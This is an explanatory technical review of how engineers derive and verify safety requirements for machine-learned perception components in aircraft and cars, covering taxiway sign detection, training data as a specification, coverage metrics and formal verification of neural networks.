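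The system can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning, so the pilot is still the main protection. A faulty warning therefore counts as a "minor" failure, for which aviation guidance allows an average probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. This limit depends on the warning's role in assisting the pilot. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar detector whose failures have minor effects when it assists a pilot, but which could need one of the two most demanding assurance levels if it fed an autonomous control system.

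Aviation engineers don't normally give software a failure probability. They give one to hardware, which can break at random, and rely on rigorous development to keep errors out of software. A trained network is as repeatable as other software, so Pai places the randomness in its inputs. If each image x turns up with probability P(x), then

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over the images that the network gets wrong.

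The failure probability depends on both the network and its surroundings. The same network would be more likely to fail if the aircraft began flying to airports where snow often covers the signs.

Pai then corrects the fault tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing warning as though the warning function had stopped working, but a warning can also be missing because the network did not recognise the sign, even when everything is running. The tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, with separate budgets for other causes such as hardware faults. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to an effective target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, or 1 in 5,000.

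The counting code uses a window of 12 images. The window's length depends on the aircraft's taxiing speed (up to 15.4 metres per second), the pilot's reaction time (3 seconds), the braking deceleration (6 metres per second squared) and the distance from which the network must be able to detect a sign (85 metres). At the maximum taxiing speed, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, so the network has roughly 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which to find the sign.

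Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image, and let k be the number of detections needed for a warning. If the images fail independently of each other, the probability of too few detections is binomial:

P(fewer than k detections) = Σ C(12, j) (1 − p)ʲ p¹²⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1

Here C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the 12 images contain the detections. Pai sets k at 6, so seven misses are enough to prevent the warning. The formula then gives the target when p is about 0.124, which Pai rounds down, requiring the network to miss the sign in at most 10 per cent of images. At exactly 10 per cent, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the system would miss about one sign in 20,000.

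Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution rather than the binomial, and arrived at a miss rate of up to 19 per cent with five detections needed. In the binomial formula, those values give about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target. Pai's requirements are too lenient in one respect, as the paper acknowledges, because they do not cover false detections. Needing fewer detections makes a missed sign less likely but a false warning more likely. The derivation also assumes that the camera works, that no other object looks like the sign and that nothing tampers with the images before they reach the network.

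### If the images fail together

The window can reduce a 10 per cent error rate to 1 in 20,000 only if a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. This is unlikely to hold for 12 images of the same sign taken within about a second, in the same light and through the same lens. The table compares three hypothetical networks that each miss the sign in 10 per cent of images and so meet the requirement.

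| How the misses occur | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.00005 | A quarter of it |
| The network misses 1 per cent of signs in all 12 images, and its other misses are independent | 0.01 | 50 times as high |
| The network gets all 12 images right or all 12 wrong | 0.1 | 500 times as high |

In the last row, the window gives no protection. The middle row is more realistic and almost as worrying, because a few dirty, faded or badly lit signs are enough to produce that result. To meet the target, fewer than 1 in 5,000 signs could be in that condition.

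Pai accepts that the images are not independent but defends the method on two grounds. First, the formula only sets the requirements, and engineers must verify the component with realistic data, in which the images do depend on each other. Second, random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. From this Pai concludes that the requirements are the minimum needed, and that any network verified to meet them will also meet the safety target.

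The second argument does not work for the 10 per cent limit, since all three networks in the table meet the limit and two of them miss the target badly. A network can also meet the target without meeting the limit. If it always misses a distant sign in the first six images and finds it in the last six, it gets half the images wrong but never fails to trigger the warning.

The first argument is sound only because Pai also keeps a requirement that the whole component's probability of failing to confirm a sign be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Engineers can test this requirement on real image sequences without assuming independence, although they will need a very large number of encounters with signs. The 10 per cent limit is then a useful training goal, but meeting it is only weak evidence of safety by itself.

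Salay and colleagues assume independence in their stopped-car study too, and describe when it fails. Errors caused by rain may be more or less independent of each other, but a problem caused by the way a particular car reflects the laser will be there in every scan. They expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) describes how a permanent fault in the processor can also make a detector miss an object in one image after another.

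Salay and colleagues suggest using separate formulas for typical and unusual cars. They had already separated crowded scenes from ordinary ones. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 ordinary scenes and 4.5 per cent of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7 and 11 per cent. At these adjusted rates, crowded scenes accounted for almost nine-tenths of the estimated risk of a hazardous run of misses, although they made up only about 4 per cent of the total. Their adjusted rate was high because there were too few of them to be sure how well the detector performed, not because it had done worse in them. Developers can use a split like this to see where they need more data, provided that somebody has thought of the condition that makes the errors cluster.

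### How developers write such requirements in practice

Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little work that systematically derives safety requirements for learned components or links them to the system's requirements. Developers typically measure a model by its accuracy, its *precision* (the share of reported objects that are real) and its *recall* (the share of real objects that it reports). Pai's limit on misses, for example, is equivalent to a recall of at least 90 per cent. Other requirements concern the training data, or *robustness*, such as the ability to detect pedestrians in rain as well as in sunshine. One proposal requires a component to recognise an object in a distorted picture if a human driver could. This avoids having to define the object, but a car whose component meets the requirement could still kill a pedestrian whom no driver could see in the dark.

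Recall is a weak measure of safety. The survey cites work showing that a component with high recall can be unsafe and one with low recall can be safe, and the taxiway networks illustrate both. The consequences of a miss also vary, since overlooking a speed limit sign matters more on a busy road than on an empty one. Robustness has no agreed formal definition, and researchers tend to study one aspect at a time, such as robustness to image noise.

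The University of York publishes some of the most detailed guidance. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for building a learned component's safety case alongside the component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system. Hawkins helped to write both AMLAS and SACE, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins find that neither explains in detail how to write a clear requirement for a learned component, how to judge it, or how to show that it follows from the higher-level requirement.

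Aviation has a similar gap. Pai notes that the available guidance does not cover how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety objective. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on these problems since 2019. In August 2025, the two standards bodies hoped to publish its guidelines in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's own list gave a target of 31 December 2026.

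The survey's strongest criticism concerns traceability. One method it reviews combines six modelling techniques and records in a matrix which elements are related, but does not explain why. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend *satisfaction arguments*, which explain why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. The taxiway example shows the benefit. Because Pai gives the derivation as well as the 10 per cent limit, a critic can find the assumption of independence and dispute it.

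Even a well-argued requirement can go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about perception systems for cars. They conclude that written requirements gradually stop matching what the systems do, as developers retrain models and replace sensors faster than anyone updates the documents. Some requirements are never written down. For example, when a system that used to detect objects starts to predict their movements as well, people begin to rely on those predictions before anyone has stated how accurate they must be. The study is too small to establish how common these problems are.

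A derivation makes some of these changes easier to manage. In the stopped-car study, a retrained detector needs new measurements of its miss rate, and the rest of the argument can stay the same. But if engineers change the tracking program to forget a car after five missed scans instead of nine, the 14 misses become 10, and they have to recalculate the limit on the detector even though the detector hasn't changed.

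## Training data as the detailed specification

The software on the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 met its detailed requirements, but those requirements no longer reflected the intent behind them. Principle 2 requires that the intent of a safety requirement be preserved at every step down to the implementation. A learned component has no written low-level requirements to check for that intent, and Banks and Ashmore proposed in 2019 that developers check the training data instead.

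### What the rule at Warsaw left out

The official Polish report, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the rule's minimum weight as 6,300 kg on each main landing-gear leg. Hawkins and colleagues put it at over 12 tons on each leg, which is close to the official figure for both legs together.

The aircraft's right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the software released the spoilers and reversers only after that. The aircraft was still moving at 72 knots when it ran off the end.

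The bank and the wet runway explain only part of the delay. *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) estimates that at 149 knots the wings still supported 49.5 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes, which left about 9 tonnes on the wheels when the rule required 12.6. Even a level landing at that speed would have kept the spoilers locked for about four seconds. The rule therefore made no allowance for a fast landing, or for a banked one on a flooded runway.

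A better rule might have narrowly prevented the accident. The rule on the Airbus A330 and A340 required only one main leg and the nose leg to be on the ground. Leyman calculated that, with that rule alone, the aircraft would have stopped 2,745 metres from the start of the runway. It would have stopped at about 2,225 metres if the crew had kept to Lufthansa's own limits on speed and tailwind. The inquiry named the crew's decisions as the cause and the aircraft's design as a factor that affected what the crew could do. Warsaw is therefore a weaker example of software causing an accident than it may seem, but it is still a good example of lost intent.

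### From intent to a list of cases

As Ashmore argued in the University of York blog post on intent, developers who cannot break a requirement down step by step can still list the cases it is meant to cover, then ask how the training data and the verification deal with each one. For example, if a crosswind landing is in the verification data but not in the training data, the tests may show that the model handles it badly, and the developers can collect more examples. If it is only in the training data, nobody knows whether the model has learned it. If it is in neither, the safest course may be to forbid landings in strong crosswinds until somebody has recorded examples of them.

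The quality of the list depends on the people who write it. Ashmore's illustrative examples do not include the high speed that Leyman found so important. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe several ways to make the search more systematic. In one, a hazard and operability study, engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each item in turn. Applying "no" to a car's data set might reveal that it contains no pedestrians at night. Applying "less" to the weight on an aircraft's wheels would lead an engineer to ask when the wheels might carry little weight on the ground, and one answer is at high speed. Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of work and still depends on expert judgement.

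### Nine areas of confidence in data

Banks and Ashmore take seven checks that the aircraft standard DO-178C applies to low-level requirements and work out what would achieve the same purpose for data.

| Check on low-level requirements | Corresponding areas of confidence in the training data |
|---|---|
| They comply with the high-level requirements | The data is sufficient; it addresses both normal and abnormal conditions |
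| They are accurate and consistent | The data is correct in form and meaning; it does not contradict itself |
| They are compatible with the target computer, on which the software will run in service | The data is compatible with the target computer |
| They are verifiable | The data is verifiable |
| They conform to standards | The data conforms to standards |
| They are traceable | The data relates to the intent of the high-level requirements |
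| They are algorithmically correct | The data relates to that intent; it contains no bias; it is correct in form and meaning |

Two of the nine areas appear twice because each supports more than one check. Banks and Ashmore regard compatibility, verifiability and conformity to standards as much the same for data as for ordinary software, though they concede that verifying general behaviour directly from data may be impossible. The other six areas need new methods.

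Since every check has at least one matching area, Banks and Ashmore suggest that the nine areas are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. This does not quite follow, because the matches show that the areas cover all the old checks, but not that every area is needed. The old checks were also designed for written requirements, so they may miss problems that only data has. Banks and Ashmore name some considerations outside the nine areas, including where the data came from, who controls it and how much processing it needs.

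### Detecting that an aircraft has landed

Banks and Ashmore illustrate the areas with a fictional medium-sized uncrewed aircraft that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip. They rule out the usual weight switch on the undercarriage for such rough ground. The designers instead use a neural network that takes in vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed. It classifies the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed.

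The training data starts with recordings of a suitable light aircraft landing on various surfaces in a range of conditions. Cost limits the number of landings, and few people would be willing to land with equipment deliberately set to fail. A generative modelling tool therefore uses the recordings to produce a larger set of *synthetic data*, artificial examples that resemble real ones.

Checking that the recorded data relates to the intent of the requirement is fairly straightforward, though unusual landings need a closer look. Checking the synthetic data takes detailed knowledge of both the aircraft and the tool. The data is also likely to be biased, because the light aircraft will have met only some of the conditions that the uncrewed one may face, and the tool can amplify any imbalance in the recordings. Sufficiency depends on variety as well as quantity. If the recordings include few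 landings on snow, for example, operators might have to keep the aircraft off snow until they have recorded more of them.

Correct data has both the right form and the right meaning. A simple program can check the form, such as whether every height falls within the altimeter's range. The meaning is harder to check, partly because an attacker may have *poisoned* the data by altering a small fraction of it. Banks and Ashmore recommend tools that look for poisoning and strict control over who can change the data.

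Suppose the altimeter fails and reports 100 feet while the other three inputs indicate a landing. Banks and Ashmore think the training data should include such cases, since one of the four inputs could reasonably fail at any time. They consider it unreasonable to expect the network to cope if three fail at once. Engineers have to make the same kind of decision for conventional software, but with a network they implement it by adding examples to the training data instead of writing a rule.

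The hardest case is a very smooth landing in wet conditions. Reflections from the water may make the altimeter read too high, while the gentle touchdown produces little acceleration. The readings look like flight, but the correct label is "landing". If an aircraft flying slowly above the strip can produce the same four readings, the data contains identical inputs with different labels, and no learning algorithm can distinguish the two situations.

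A simple calculation shows the limit. Let q be the proportion of moments with these readings in which the aircraft is landing, the rest being flight. The best a network can do is to give the more common answer every time, so its error rate on these readings is at least

min(q, 1 − q)

If q is 0.3, the network will be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help. Banks and Ashmore suggest adding a sensor to supply the missing information. They also expect statistical analysis to help find such contradictions, for instance by picking out examples that share a label but have very different readings.

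Without another sensor, the designers have to decide which mistake is worse. If the software detects a landing too early and cuts the engine, the result could be disastrous, but if it detects the landing too late, the aircraft could run off the strip. The Airbus designers, facing a similar choice, guarded against releasing the spoilers in the air. For a learned component, designers should make this choice partly through the loss function.

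### How far data can replace written requirements

Unlike the rule at Warsaw, which covered every possible weight, recorded landings cover only the weights that occurred. If every recording with up to 5 tonnes on each leg is labelled "in the air" and every recording with 8 tonnes or more is labelled "on the ground", a model that switches at 5.5 tonnes fits these recordings perfectly, and so does one that switches at 7.5. The two models disagree about an aircraft with 6.5 tonnes on each leg, and the data don't show which is right. Salay and Czarnecki rejected training sets as specifications for much the same reason.

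Training data does not completely specify a model's behaviour. Banks and Ashmore accept that the learning algorithm and the structure of the network also shape it. In a worked example from the British standards body BSI, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), developers train many different models to recognise road signs. They keep those that meet the safety requirements and then choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections. They have to make this choice because the data does not settle which compromise is best.

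Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, agree that a parameter in a network can be linked to a requirement only through the data. But because the same data can produce many models, they think regulators may need the history of the training data less than they need the finished model and an independent test set. Their example is a network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. The developers trained it on 23,442 real images from 45 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones. A separate certification team would keep the test set of 3,488 real images from nine other flights, and images from the same landing could not appear in both sets.

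This approach is attractive because a regulator can examine the finished model without judging every training decision. But a test set, like the training data, consists of examples, and nine flights can include only a few combinations of weather, light and runway. A good test result also does not rule out poisoned training data. An attacker might teach the network to fail only when a particular marking appears beside the runway, and a test set without that marking would not reveal the fault. The history of the training data therefore matters even if the finished model does well in tests, especially for military systems.

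Written requirements can also be wrong, even when they are unambiguous and easy to trace, as the rule at Warsaw was. Recordings can contain situations that nobody thought to write down. If designers had compared the 6,300 kg threshold with data from fast landings on wet runways, they might have noticed the conflict. Data can therefore be used to correct a rule as well as to replace one, provided that somebody has recorded the difficult cases.

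The missing level of requirements also matters less where a failure would do little harm. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examines the DO-178C objectives for level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects. Developers can write the high-level requirements in ordinary text and test the model against them. The paper concludes that a learned component can meet the level D objectives despite problems with traceability and verification, if developers follow the proposed process. Meeting those objectives might be enough for a warning like the one in Pai's taxiway example, but not for a component that controls the aircraft.

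Banks and Ashmore's claim holds up best in a modest form. Training data contains much of the detail that low-level requirements would otherwise provide, so a flaw in the data can cause the same kind of harm as a flaw in a requirement. But good data does not guarantee good behaviour, and Banks and Ashmore are about right to call their nine areas a "bare minimum".

### Synthetic data for dangerous cases

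Synthetic data can supply cases that are unsafe to record. Durand and colleagues generated images with the sun in the camera's view and with the aircraft in dangerous positions. Abbaspour and colleagues describe Adver-City, a data set made in a driving simulator that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog.

A synthetic example depends on a model of the world. If a tool has learned only from dry landings, the wet landings it generates will reflect a guess about how water affects the altimeter. Durand and colleagues therefore want developers to check any simulator against real flights. In Hawkins's example, the developers use simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add rain and glare, then inspect a random sample of the AI-generated pictures. Inspectors can spot pictures that look wrong to a person, but they may miss small flaws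 that affect a neural network.

Using synthetic data for verification as well as training creates a further risk. If the same program adds fog to both the training and test images, a model may learn to handle that program's fog, pass the test and then fail in real fog. Durand and colleagues avoid this by allowing only real images in the certification set, which means the set can't include situations too dangerous to photograph. They separately use simulation to estimate how often the network will fail across its operating conditions, and this estimate still depends on how realistic the simulator is.

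### Data requirements in the guidance of 2025 and 2026

The car industry has gone furthest in turning these ideas into a procedure. ISO/PAS 8800, its guidance on AI safety, sets out a life cycle for data sets, from writing their requirements to maintaining them in service. Developers must look for gaps in the data that could cause a safety requirement to be violated, then prevent those gaps or reduce their effects. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the guidance emphasises tracing each safety requirement to the corresponding data requirements and back.

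The approach in ISO/PAS 8800 differs slightly from Banks and Ashmore's proposal to treat the data itself as the low-level requirements. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers write requirements that the data must meet, so people can read these requirements and trace them to both the safety requirement and the images. The data then becomes more like source code, which developers check against a written document.

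In Hawkins's example, a system has to detect stop signs in 95 per cent of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres of the car. From this and related requirements, the developers derive how well the model must perform and in what conditions. They then write five requirements for the data and check the data set against each one.

| Requirement on the data | What the developers find and do |
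|---|---|
| The images represent what the car's camera will see | A different camera took them, but its performance is comparable and the resolution is identical |
| Every sign is one found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that do not apply in the UK |
| The box drawn around a sign contains all of it, even if something hides part of it | The developers train the labelling staff and check a random sample |
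| Each kind of sign has the same number of images | Some wildlife warnings are rare, so the developers merge them into one class; they also discard surplus speed limit signs |
| The images cover every viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage | Too few show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic images |

Some of these remedies solve less than they appear to. Removing German signs eliminates irrelevant images but does not add the British signs that have no German equivalent. Merging the wildlife warnings balances the classes, but the model can no longer distinguish between animals. That is probably harmless if the car responds the same way to every animal, but it changes what the component does, so somebody should check the change against the hazards.

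The last requirement is the most demanding. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Multiplying these gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

The collection has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 of each kind. Even if the developers spread the images perfectly, they would not have one of each sign in every combination of features. Some combinations may be impossible, and synthetic images can fill many of the gaps, but a few more features would multiply the number of combinations again. The overrun at Warsaw involved a bank, standing water and high speed together, so checking each condition separately would not be enough.

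ISO/PAS 8800 also names nine properties of safe data, which Abbaspour and colleagues list as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Several closely match Banks and Ashmore's areas. Independence is a valuable addition. It means that information must not leak from the training data into the test data. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of splitting successive video frames between the two sets. The model is then tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on, so its score is weak evidence of how it will perform on new roads. Taking all the data from the same streets in the same weather causes a similar problem.

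*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. It argues that engineers have no such targets for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions while a human stands ready to take over. Developers of such a car could trace every data requirement to a target and still not know whether the target was strict enough.

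Other fields are also paying more attention to data. *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), includes measures for cases where data could contribute to a hazardous situation. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) covers all kinds of data and restates the "four plus one" principles for it. Its second principle keeps the original phrase about preserving intent "throughout requirements decomposition". The guidance says it does not specifically require a formal hierarchy of requirements, because it has to suit many kinds of system. But it does require developers to trace data requirements between each level of the design, which will be awkward for a learned component that has few such levels.

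The Club has also added a sixth principle, which requires developers to maintain all the others whenever they change a system or use it in a new way. This principle matters a great deal if training data serves as a specification. When developers add a winter's landings to the landing detector's data and retrain it, they need to check whether their earlier evidence still applies, including for the summer landings that the network previously classified correctly.

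## Showing that a learned component meets its requirements

Principle 3 requires evidence that software satisfies its safety requirements. NASA did not test Mars Polar Lander's software adequately, even though it was ordinary hand-written code. The lander launched on 3 January 1999 and was lost on 3 December, during its descent. (Hawkins and colleagues date the loss to January, apparently confusing it with the launch.) As the landing legs unfolded, they jolted the sensors, and the resulting false touchdown signal probably made the software shut down the engines. NASA's engineers had done too little *fault injection*, which means deliberately feeding software false signals to see how it responds, and their test environment was too limited to expose flaws in the touchdown software.

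With hindsight, the missing test is easy to write. It would send a brief touchdown signal high above the ground and check that the engines keep running. Testing a learned component is harder, because engineers may need a person to say what the right output is for each input, and they have no obvious way to tell when they have tested enough. Researchers have tried measuring how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network and proving mathematically how a network behaves. Developers mostly rely on simulation and on tests with data kept out of training.

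### Counting neurons instead of lines of code

Engineers can find gaps in their testing of conventional software by looking for code that no test has run. This does not work for a neural network, because processing a few images can run all of its code, whatever the network has learned.

In 2017 the developers of a testing tool called DeepXplore proposed counting neurons, the units of the network, instead. In many networks, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its weighted sum is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron is *active* if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. For a set of tests,

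neuron coverage = (neurons active in at least one test) / (all neurons)

A neuron that never becomes active is a little like a line of code that never runs. But coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network of six neurons, where coverage is 67 per cent with a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent with one of 0.75. A safety requirement provides no basis for choosing between these thresholds.

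High neuron coverage is also easy to reach. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, measured it on ten networks that recognise handwritten digits. Pictures of the digit 0 alone covered more than 90 per cent of the neurons, so a test set of only zeros would have looked nearly complete. Other researchers had proposed dividing each neuron's output range into sections and requiring the tests to reach every section. With two sections per neuron, the zeros still covered more than 90 per cent.

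### A criterion adapted from aviation

Sun and colleagues, three of whom worked at Dstl, published four stricter criteria in 2019. The criteria adapt modified condition/decision coverage, an aviation measure that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. In the adapted version, each neuron is a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions.

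The criterion closest to the original is *sign-sign coverage*. Let s(n, x) be +1 if the weighted sum entering neuron n is zero or more for input x, and −1 if the sum is negative. Take a neuron a in one layer and a neuron d in the next. Two test inputs x and y cover the pair (a, d) if

- s(a, x) ≠ s(a, y)
- s(b, x) = s(b, y) for every other neuron b in the same layer as a
- s(d, x) ≠ s(d, y)

The coverage of the whole network is the share of such pairs that the tests cover.

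Sun and colleagues work through a small network, part of which is enough here. It has two inputs, p and q, which feed three neurons with the sums

a = 4p + q, b = −2q, c = −p + q

A neuron in the next layer combines their outputs:

d = 2 ReLU(a) − 7 ReLU(b) + ReLU(c)

| Sum entering the neuron | Test 1: p = 0.1, q = 0 | Test 2: p = 0, q = −1 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | −1 | Changes |
| b | 0 | 2 | Stays the same |
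| c | −0.1 | −1 | Stays the same |
| d | 0.8 | −14 | Changes |

The two tests cover the pair (a, d), but they do not show that a can change the sign of d independently, which is what covering the pair is supposed to show. If only a had changed, d would have fallen from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. d became negative because b, which has a weight of −7, rose from 0 to 2. Under the criterion, b counts as unchanged because its sign stayed the same. Engineers can hold a condition in ordinary code fixed because it is either true or false, but a neuron's value can change a great deal without changing sign.

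The other three criteria also count large changes in a neuron's value, but they do not hold the other neurons' values fixed either. Someone also has to decide what counts as large. Sun and colleagues used factors of 2 and 5, which they admit they chose empirically.

They generated tests using the fact that a ReLU network is a linear function once the signs of all its neurons are fixed. A standard solver can then find the smallest change to an input that produces a desired pattern of signs. For larger networks they used a faster search that isn't guaranteed to find a suitable pair of inputs.

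On the ten digit-recognition networks, the generated tests achieved sign-sign coverage of 87 to 100 per cent. Between 6 and 19 per cent of the test pairs were *adversarial examples*, in which two nearly identical pictures receive different labels. This supports the criterion less than it appears to, because the solver looked for the smallest possible changes, and such a search is likely to find adversarial examples whatever the coverage criterion. Ordinary test pictures gave better evidence. As Sun and colleagues added more kinds of digit to the test set, sign-sign coverage rose roughly in step, whereas neuron coverage was already near its maximum. Sign-sign coverage therefore seems to measure the variety of a test set, which is useful to know even if it does not reveal faults.

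### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Two years later, Ashmore, one of the Dstl researchers behind the new criteria, was cautious about their value. In *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, Ashmore and Banks (2021) listed four conditions that make structural coverage informative for conventional software: the requirements are complete, engineers can break them down, behaviour is closely linked to the structure of the code, and coverage is easy to measure. They concluded, without running an experiment, that none of these holds for neural networks. Even measuring coverage can be difficult, because highly optimised hardware may not give access to each neuron's output.

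They concluded that the coverage measures of the time could not provide the confidence that coverage provides for conventional software. But they thought developers could still use the measures to check whether new training data exercises the network differently from the old, to choose between two networks that perform equally well, or to watch for unusual patterns of activity once a network is in service.

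Harel-Canada and colleagues had already tested the main assumption behind neuron coverage, that raising it makes a set of tests better. To raise coverage, they modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples by adding a term that rewards activity spread more evenly across the neurons. They then generated 2,095 test sets, containing more than 200,000 pictures in all, for eight networks that recognised digits or objects or steered a car. If the assumption were right, the networks would have made mistakes more often on the sets with higher coverage.

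Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong increase in the number of errors found as neuron coverage rose, and 33 showed a negative relationship. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures less realistic. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. Their evidence against using it as a target for generating tests is strong, but it is less conclusive about other kinds of fault because they counted only successful adversarial attacks.

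Researchers responded by inventing more measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys measures that follow paths of activity through several layers, or group similar patterns of activity into clusters. One prominent measure, neural coverage (NLC), uses the variance of each neuron's outputs and how the outputs of different neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, found that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure.

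In their simplest example, one neuron outputs 10 and −10 in two tests, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, so the larger set of tests gets the lower score. The inventors of NLC avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same pictures 20 times, the score varied by up to 10 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

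Coverage criteria have also done poorly at finding errors in language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested old and new criteria on five models. Inputs designed to cause errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that the measures mostly respond to novelty. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of successful attacks by less than 5 per cent. The criteria did better at measuring diversity, as sign-sign coverage had in 2019, but Ren and colleagues call them "largely a placebo" for finding errors. A team could reasonably use such a measure to look for gaps in its test data, but a high score would be poor evidence that the component meets its requirements.

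### Proving how a network behaves

*Formal verification* tries to prove what a network does with every input in a stated range, instead of trying inputs one at a time. The property is usually *local robustness*. For a picture x, the network f must satisfy

f(x′) = f(x) for every picture x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

The allowance ε is typically small, perhaps two or three brightness levels out of 256. The range still contains far too many pictures to test, so a solver calculates limits on the network's output instead.

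A made-up network with one input shows how. Let x lie anywhere between 0 and 2, and let

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 1), m = a − b + 0.5

Here m is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. The solver has to prove that m is always positive. The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron separately. Since a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1, m is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. This lower bound is negative, so it doesn't settle whether m is always positive. In fact, m never gets that low, because no value of x makes a = 0 and b = 1 at the same time.

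Better solvers keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. In this range a equals x, and b is never more than x/2, so

m ≥ x − x/2 + 0.5 = x/2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5

which proves the property. If these limits are also too loose, the solver can split the problem into cases. Splitting the range at x = 1 allows even the simple method to succeed, since m is then at least 0.5 in both halves. But splitting is expensive. If a solver has to consider k neurons both on and off, it may face as many as 2 to the power of k cases.

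In 2019 Sun and colleagues wrote that exact methods typically worked only on networks with a few hundred hidden neurons. Solvers now attempt far larger ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest with 3,618 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits like those above with splitting, and runs on graphics processors. The contest's networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and other trained numbers) to 138 million, and those for recognising traffic signs had up to 1.7 million. These are the sizes of the networks in the problems set, and a solver can run out of time on a problem without proving anything. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty. One group of networks had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so there were far fewer directions to search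 than with a picture.

Neural network verification is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools in 2025. Eleven teams did so in 2026. The tool that came second in 2026, vibecheck, took two months to build with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

Engineers also need grounds for trusting the solver. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but a "verified" result is still not always a proof. The developer of one entry, SobolBox, says that its positive results are unsound because they rest on sampling. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas processors round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the answer for an input very close to a boundary, so a proof that assumes exact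 arithmetic may not hold for the chip in a vehicle.

### Why a robust network can still fail its requirement

A network that labels every picture "speed limit" is perfectly robust, even though it never recognises a stop sign. Engineers can rule out such a network by starting from pictures with known correct labels, but then their proofs apply only to those pictures and slight variations of them.

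Sun and colleagues express the difference formally. If F(x) is the label that perfect perception would give and F̂(x) is the network's label, the real requirement is

F̂(x) = F(x) for every input x

Nobody can write down F or label every possible picture, so researchers accept a substitute test. A new picture passes if it is close enough to a correctly labelled one and receives the same label. A proof of local robustness shows that every picture in a small range would pass.

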